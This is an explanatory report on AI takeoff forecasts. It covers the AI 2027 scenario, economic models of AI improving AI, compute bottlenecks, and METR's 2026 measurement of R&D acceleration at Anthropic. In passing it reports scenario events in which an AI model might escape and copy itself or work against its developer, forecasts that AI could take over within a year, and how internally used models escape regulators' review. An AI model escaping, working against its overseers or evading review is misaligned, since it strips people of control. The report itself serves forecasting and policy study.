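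A high multiplier can also be short-lived. If human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year, a jump to a multiplier of 100 would make the cost halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten more halvings are possible, progress would stop after 18 to 37 days.

The table gives the scenario's main dates. The last two multipliers come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a technical supplement to the scenario.

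| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's staff write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outdoes the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI outdoes the best human AI researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, thinking about 50 times as fast as people | 50 |
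| November 2027 | AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

AI 2027 puts nine months between superhuman coding and superintelligence. That is a "moderate" takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but most people would now call it fast.

The multiplier for algorithmic progress in March is only four, even though OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. This is because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI makes coding about 100 times faster, but people still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. If coding took up half of a project, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. They arrive at a multiplier of roughly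 five by adding other gains. For example, a company with unlimited coders has less need to divide its computing power among several projects to keep its chips busy while some teams write code.

By June, computing power has become the bottleneck. OpenBrain uses about four times as much of it for experiments as for running the AI researchers that design them.

To estimate how long each later step takes, Kokotajlo and Lifland first ask how long people would need without help from AI or more computing power for training. They then shorten that time using the multiplier, which rises as the work proceeds.

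| Step | Years of human-only research, central estimate | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15 per cent chance that no further work is needed | 1.5 to 10 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |

The middle step requires nineteen years of human research, which would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. Because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, the forecast is about four months. The central estimates for all the steps add up to 118 years of human research, which is longer than the field of AI has existed, and the forecast is that this work would take about a year.

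If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, however, the forecast's 80 per cent range for superintelligence still runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore allow at least a one-in-ten chance that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes more than seventy years, and they later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The scenario's nine months is one possibility within this wide range. Whether the loop speeds up at all, or fades as new ideas become harder to find, depends on assumptions that economists and forecasters have since put into explicit models.

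### Why internal use matters

Alexander expected AI companies to be early adopters because they can use their own systems with few of the delays that customers and regulators cause elsewhere. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies already do this, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the ability to do faster AI research perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI.

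In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain plans from the start to automate AI research. It designs Agent-1 to be good at AI research above all. In January 2027 it keeps Agent-2 to itself, citing the model's dangers, though its real reason is to concentrate on research. It also withholds the full Agent-3 from the public while copies of the model take over the laboratory's work.

Slow adoption elsewhere does not directly delay this loop, but it could leave it short of money for computers. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and has capital expenditures of $200 billion, so it depends on investors who expect far more customers later. Those investors could lose patience if adoption is slow.

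The company also has internal frictions. In June 2027, some staff hold up their AI teams by micromanaging them. The systems still lack the best researchers' feel for which experiments are promising, and removing all the people would halve the pace of research. But only the company's own management has to solve these problems, and it has a strong incentive to do so quickly.

### Who finds out, and when

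In AI 2027, regulators who oversee particular uses of AI have little access to the most capable models. A medicines regulator might review Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model that OpenBrain releases in July 2027, if a hospital wanted to use it, but it would not review Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally. The UK's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment, so the institute does not see the models it keeps internal. An agreement that also covered internal use would have closed this gap, whatever the speed of takeoff.

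Other people do get warnings, at very different times.

| Date in the scenario | Who learns what | Time left before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself | 11 months |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US security officials | 10 months |
| July 2027 | The public gets Agent-3-mini, a week after outside evaluators | 5 months |
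| October 2027 | A newspaper reports that Agent-4 may be working against the company | 2 months |

OpenBrain therefore has most of a year to respond to the warning, while Congress has two months. At a multiplier of 50, overall progress is about 25 times as fast as before, so a two-month inquiry would span roughly four years of progress at the old rate. By the time Congress sends out subpoenas and the White House sets up a committee to manage OpenBrain jointly with the company, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its daily operations and cybersecurity.

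In AI 2027, government fails partly because of the speed of AI progress and partly because officials have no agreed reason to stop. The President could act in February, but his advisers fear that nationalising OpenBrain would ruin it, so he settles for stricter security. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2 that month, stopping begins to look like surrender. In October, the argument against pausing is again that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. If the takeoff were twice as slow, the same officials would have more time but would still make the same choice. They can act quickly when they want something, as when their contract with OpenBrain requires security clearances for its staff within two months.

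### The argument over speed limits

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a laboratory cannot produce such AI on its own. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so they expect real-world trials to limit how fast anyone can build it.

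The AI Futures Project's reply builds on Alexander's point that current AI learns inefficiently. Better algorithms can reduce the number of examples a system needs, so the group models that number as a variable rather than a fixed limit. It sees no reason for improvement to stop at the human level, especially as people differ so much in how quickly they learn. It makes the same argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and a system that learned efficiently might learn a great deal from them.

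This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the history of driverless cars that AI will take two decades to learn every difficult skill, but it is weaker where the information does not exist yet, as with the results of an unfinished clinical trial. The group adds that superintelligence could help remove other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape, but that assumes the loop has already produced superintelligence.

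The objection applies less to AI research than to medicine, because AI experiments run on the company's own computers. Even so, *AI 2027* accepts a version of it. In the scenario, OpenBrain struggles to teach its systems research judgement because feedback is slow and data are scarce. The objection is strongest against the four months between August 2027, when AI surpasses the best AI researchers, and December, when it surpasses the best people at everything. For that to happen, skills that AI learned in the laboratory would have to carry over to law, medicine and politics with very little practice. *Lab vs. Life* reports the suggestion that they might, because a system able to manage very large programming projects would pick up general abilities such as planning. The scenario's final stage depends on this conjecture.

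The loss-of-control view doesn't require AI to be broadly capable. In AI 2027, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. A system with superhuman skill only at hacking and AI research, both of which it can practise on computers, could be dangerous long before it could run a hospital. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that broadly capable AI needs years of contact with the world and still be wrong that the dangers will take as long to arrive.

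### How the forecast has fared

Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* expected superintelligence in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the earlier date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other writers expected slower progress, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

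At publication, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, according to Asterisk, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation.

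In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though a different average, which counts each prediction separately, gives 75 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and probably a little later, because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

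The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the argument, was only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this score was low mainly because they had misjudged the starting point. They had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and the speedup reached their assumed starting level only by the end of that year. The rate of increase since then was close to what they had predicted. This supports the growth rate they forecast, but it also shows how hard the speedup is to observe, since they misjudged its value in the month they published.

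They also disagreed about revenue. Kokotajlo noted that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's projections, which he took as a sign that their AI was really useful. Second Thoughts replied that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined was huge for such a young technology but small for models as capable as the benchmarks implied.

During 2026 the forecasts became shorter again, moving closer to the original dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He estimated that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In July, a preliminary check raised the scenario's overall score from 65 to about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5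 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

The large revision came in November, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had previously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself had sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. The lead is smaller under the scenario's rule of thumb that algorithms supply half of all progress. By that rule, a factor of 1.7 overall means algorithmic progress is about 2.4 times as fast, a level OpenBrain passes around the end of 2026. By either calculation, the measure that had been furthest behind in February had caught up.

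All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That milestone is close to strong AGI, so their median forecasts for strong AGI now fall around the end of 2027 or somewhat later.

There are reasons to be cautious about such a large change. The biggest influence on it was a single investigation of one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026, which is a reason to doubt its predictions for 2027. But most of the group's simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on that model, also point to the second half of 2027, and the slowest points to mid-2028.

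The episode also supports the scenario's claim about internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only with data on unreleased models. Outsiders had this data because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

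Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. It also notes that many people remain sceptical. A legislature that had planned around the group's medians in November 2025 would have allowed itself four to ten years, but twelve months later the same forecasters thought it might have little more than one.

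## Models of AI improving AI, and when progress accelerates or fades

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on whether AI adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each improvement takes less time than the last; otherwise progress slows, even when no people are involved to delay it. Economists have studied this problem in other industries for decades, and since 2023 several groups have applied their equations to AI.

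### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that A doubles when the same computers can do twice as much research. Let C be all the research effort that has gone into software so far, and let r be the number of times A doubles when C doubles. Then A is proportional to C^r, so C is proportional to A^(1/r).

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effort made each month is proportional to A. The growth rate of C is this month's effort divided by the total so far, which is proportional to A / A^(1/r), or A^(1 − 1/r). A's growth rate is r times C's, so it is also proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). As software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

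The same result is easier to see one doubling at a time. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8 | 26 months |
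| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | about 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At r = 1.5, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 29 months. That is impossible, so any explosion must end when software approaches some limit.

The table also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 23 per cent. With this assumption, the threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually. At r = 1.5 the second and third doublings take 5.6 and 5.2 months, and at r = 0.7 they take 6.6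 and 7.2 months.

The equations are based on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. They entered the takeoff debate through Davidson's 2023 model, which produced the forecast of about three years from 20 per cent automation to full automation. That model also covered chip research and spending on computers, and it used computing power as a common unit for all of these. At the time, Davidson put the chance that software alone would cross the threshold at about 65 per cent.

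### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times the research workforce has doubled. Epoch AI tried to improve these estimates in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The best data come from computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Eth and Davidson (2025) used such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that an explosion is plausible. Their paper and Davidson and Houlden's both came from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

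The figure of 1.4 describes human researchers who had more computing power every year, so Davidson and Houlden adjusted it to fit AI researchers with a fixed amount.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other work after training adds more | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
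| Researchers have no larger computers to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate at first. Several of their adjustments are large enough to reverse this conclusion. For example, they double r to allow for greater capability, a compromise between factors of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would make the final estimate of r almost exactly 1.

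The underlying data are also poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), two Epoch AI researchers estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers. All three central estimates were above 1, and the one for language models was the highest. But the estimates were so uncertain that, taken together, they included values both above and below 1. Counting a field's papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. Counting one company's staff and computers leaves out academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would make total effort grow more slowly and raise r.

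The output of AI software research is no easier to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, part of that progress would stop once computing power stopped growing, and r during an explosion would be lower than the historical record suggests.

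### How large an explosion could be

We can infer little about how far progress will go from whether it accelerates. Davidson and Houlden model progress from the point when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI copies, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the copies share the same computers, so their median estimate is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast (range 2 to 32). They also estimate that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits.

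They then ran the model many times with different values for each quantity.

| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to more computing power. Because they hold computing power fixed, software has to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely hold a topic for a few paragraphs, from ChatGPT. They roughly calculate a 20 per cent chance that an explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

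An institution could face a year of unusually fast change even if the loop fades and there is no intelligence explosion. With r at 0.7 and median values for everything else, their equations give a little over three years of software progress in the first year, or about a year and a half of overall progress.

The size of that burst is largely guesswork. Interviewers asked five AI researchers for the overall speed-up from such a system, and the average answer was a factor of 5. The average rose to 14 when they asked about each source of the speed-up separately. The limits of software are even harder to estimate. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson agreed that the range for these limits should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

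### Computing power as the bottleneck

Research on AI needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computers to test them. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested a simple way to combine the two in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling it through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). Labour here means how fast the staff work, and adding more staff at the same speed would help less. Greenblatt attributes a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, so doubling all of it would require the staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

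The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt intends them only for increases of less than about 30 times. He finds a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, in which case doubling software progress would take 2.7 or 10 times the labour, respectively. Tadepalli (2026) uses the equation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to argue that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

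Adding computing power to the model also raises the threshold for an explosion. When A doubles and computing power stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55 instead of 2. If the effort used to define r includes both labour and computing power, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for an explosion to occur. Ho and Whitfill estimate labour's exponent at only about a third, based on how AI companies divide their spending. This cuts the effective value of r to about a third of its original value, and all their estimates of it fall below 1.

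Much of the disagreement with Forethought comes from this adjustment. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, at the same step. They point out that extra computing power has not let companies run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models have grown too. If they had cut r by two-thirds, their final estimate would have been about 0.5.

Even Greenblatt's equation is optimistic in one respect, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in this equation it is 1. Below 1, both inputs are essential, and progress hits a ceiling however many AI researchers a company has. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, quotes an Epoch AI article that offers 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital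 in US manufacturing, as a guide. At 0.7, with Greenblatt's weights, unlimited labour would make research only about 6.4 times as fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an extreme version in which progress in algorithms depends only on computing power for experiments, so adding AI researchers would make no difference.

A ceiling of this kind prevents a lasting explosion whatever the value of r, but progress could still speed up sharply for a while. Research that ran six times as fast for a year would leave most regulators far behind.

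There is little direct evidence on how easily research labour and computing power can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two could replace each other fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but that both were essential in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by about 40 per cent, which suggests a weaker bottleneck than the roughly 65 per cent slowdown implied by Greenblatt's equation. But they were estimating the effect of a shortage they had never experienced. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring what they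 achieve, which would provide much better evidence.

### Two estimates from autumn 2026

Most of these models treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a fixed set of computers, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do.

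An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, with a return above 1 on each. If only efficiency improves, the company has plenty of AI labour but still waits for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. His estimate of the return on efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would therefore do the most to settle whether an explosion would occur. The model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, so a shortage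 of computers for experiments or training could still stop an explosion that occurs in the simulations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses current data to estimate how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, raises the productivity of AI research. The paper calculates that the loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. It roughly estimates the gain at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and reports signs that it is rising.

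A threshold like this is useful to a regulator because it applies before AI has automated all research. But the gap between the 9 and 15 per cent figures is small compared with the errors in either. The 9 per cent relies on companies' own reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and the 15 per cent relies on a model with several uncertain inputs.

### The sceptics' case

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already improves AI, but expects the process to lose too much along the way to cause a fast takeoff. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. One reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Training a leading model involves trade-offs among many abilities, and a better score often doesn't make the model more useful.

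Lambert also expects little benefit from adding more agents. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will keep control of the budget, because no company is likely to give AI systems unsupervised control of billions of dollars' worth of computers.

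The existing models already include some of these losses. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers adds only 23 per cent to the pace, which is a severe penalty for working in parallel, but progress can still accelerate in their model. The limit on how many agents a person can direct would disappear if AI learned to direct them. Lambert's point about narrow research is harder to answer. Tadepalli's return on capability comes from tasks with clear measures of success, so it is too high if AI can't do the most difficult part of the job.

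In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

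Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate is much closer to the threshold. It would have to increase about 1.7 times to go from 9 to 15 per cent. The two comparisons may not measure exactly the same thing, but the wide gap between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, before METR published its estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. That estimate weakens the claim that the loop has had little effect so far, although a doubling is not a runaway process.

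A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up software progress a great deal while companies keep buying computers. Suppose r is 0.7, AI does all the research, and the number of computers it runs on grows at rate n. If software improves at rate g, research effort grows at g + n. In the long run software improves 0.7 times as fast as effort grows, so g = 0.7(g + n), which gives g ≈ 2.3n. If AI did the same research but never got better at it, g would be 0.7n. The loop therefore more than triples the pace of software progress, even though it is too weak to cause an explosion. Naam's point about resources still applies, because progress would fade if the supply of computers stopped growing.

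Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he expects AI to look godlike by 2040 either way. But whether AI gets there in one year or fourteen matters a lot to a legislature.

### What the models imply for response windows

Suppose the first clear warning is the full automation of research at one company, and a danger arises after a further three years' worth of progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden's figures then imply about a 60 per cent chance that the response window is a year or less, and about a 40 per cent chance that it is four months or less. A three-year legislative process would almost certainly be too late unless it began well before the warning.

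Some warning should come earlier, because AI will assist researchers before it replaces them. But AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise makes visibility into the automation of research its first policy priority. Tadepalli's results support this, because the rate of efficiency progress is the most important unknown in his model and companies can measure it.

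The forecasts also leave out any institutional response. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to let people understand its systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Their figures therefore describe how fast progress could be if nobody slowed it down. A rule requiring a month of testing between generations would matter little today but would become the main limit on speed if each generation otherwise took a few weeks.

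Inferring AI's power in the world from these models is harder. In most of them, A measures how useful AI is for AI research, and three years of progress in A need not mean three years of progress in medicine, persuasion or weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. The response window for a danger therefore depends on which abilities the danger requires, and could be much shorter for hacking than for anything that needs factories or clinical trials.

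The equations also don't show who would control the new systems. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If the software loop faded, AI could still speed up chip design and production. They expect an explosion driven by chips to start more gradually and spread power across many countries and industries. It could still become very fast, but governments would be able to see the factories being built.

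## Measurements in 2026 of how far AI speeds up AI research

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the data needed to test these growth models. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI.

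### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the assessment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

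Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's consent, but METR could disclose any removal and whether a finding depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's staff saw this evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they did not all agree.

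Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR disclosed this, and also that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and its record gives them some reason to. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

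METR also contradicted Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Officials who relied on the public version in August had to wait two to three months for that correction.

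### A speed multiplier between 1.1 and 2.9

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

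The table shows METR's estimates and the response window each would give if a danger follows its first clear warning by an amount of progress that would have taken two years at the old pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed multiplier | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 | about 13 months |
| AECI, 95 per cent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 16 to 9 months |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 22 to 8 months |
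| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 12 months (18 to 8) |

The 95 per cent interval allows for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. The choice of method matters more, because at 1.1, the bottom of the wider range, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. An agency that needs fifteen months to respond would act in time at 1.4 but about two months late at 1.9.

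METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look larger than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to Anthropic's own progress.

All these figures measure performance on well-specified tasks that a computer or another AI model can mark. METR is uncertain how this performance relates to wider abilities. The benchmarks are also close to saturation. The best models already get most of the answers right, so large conclusions rest on small differences in score.

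The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's smaller models, was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

### Eight times as much code

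Anthropic has published figures that look much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate what this implied for the researchers' total output. Every model he tried gave a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

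Eight times as much code can yield much less than eight times as much research. If research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × everything else^(2/3), and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and by this formula output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

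Staff estimates vary even more. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model increased productivity about fourfold. Redwood Research explained that this should mean the company would be equally well off if its technical employees had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt thought a gain of that size was very unlikely. By November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold.

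Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) gave lower estimates. The median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. Gains in speed usually overstate gains in value, since people use some of the time they save on less important tasks. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR doubted even these answers, because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

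OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than those measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

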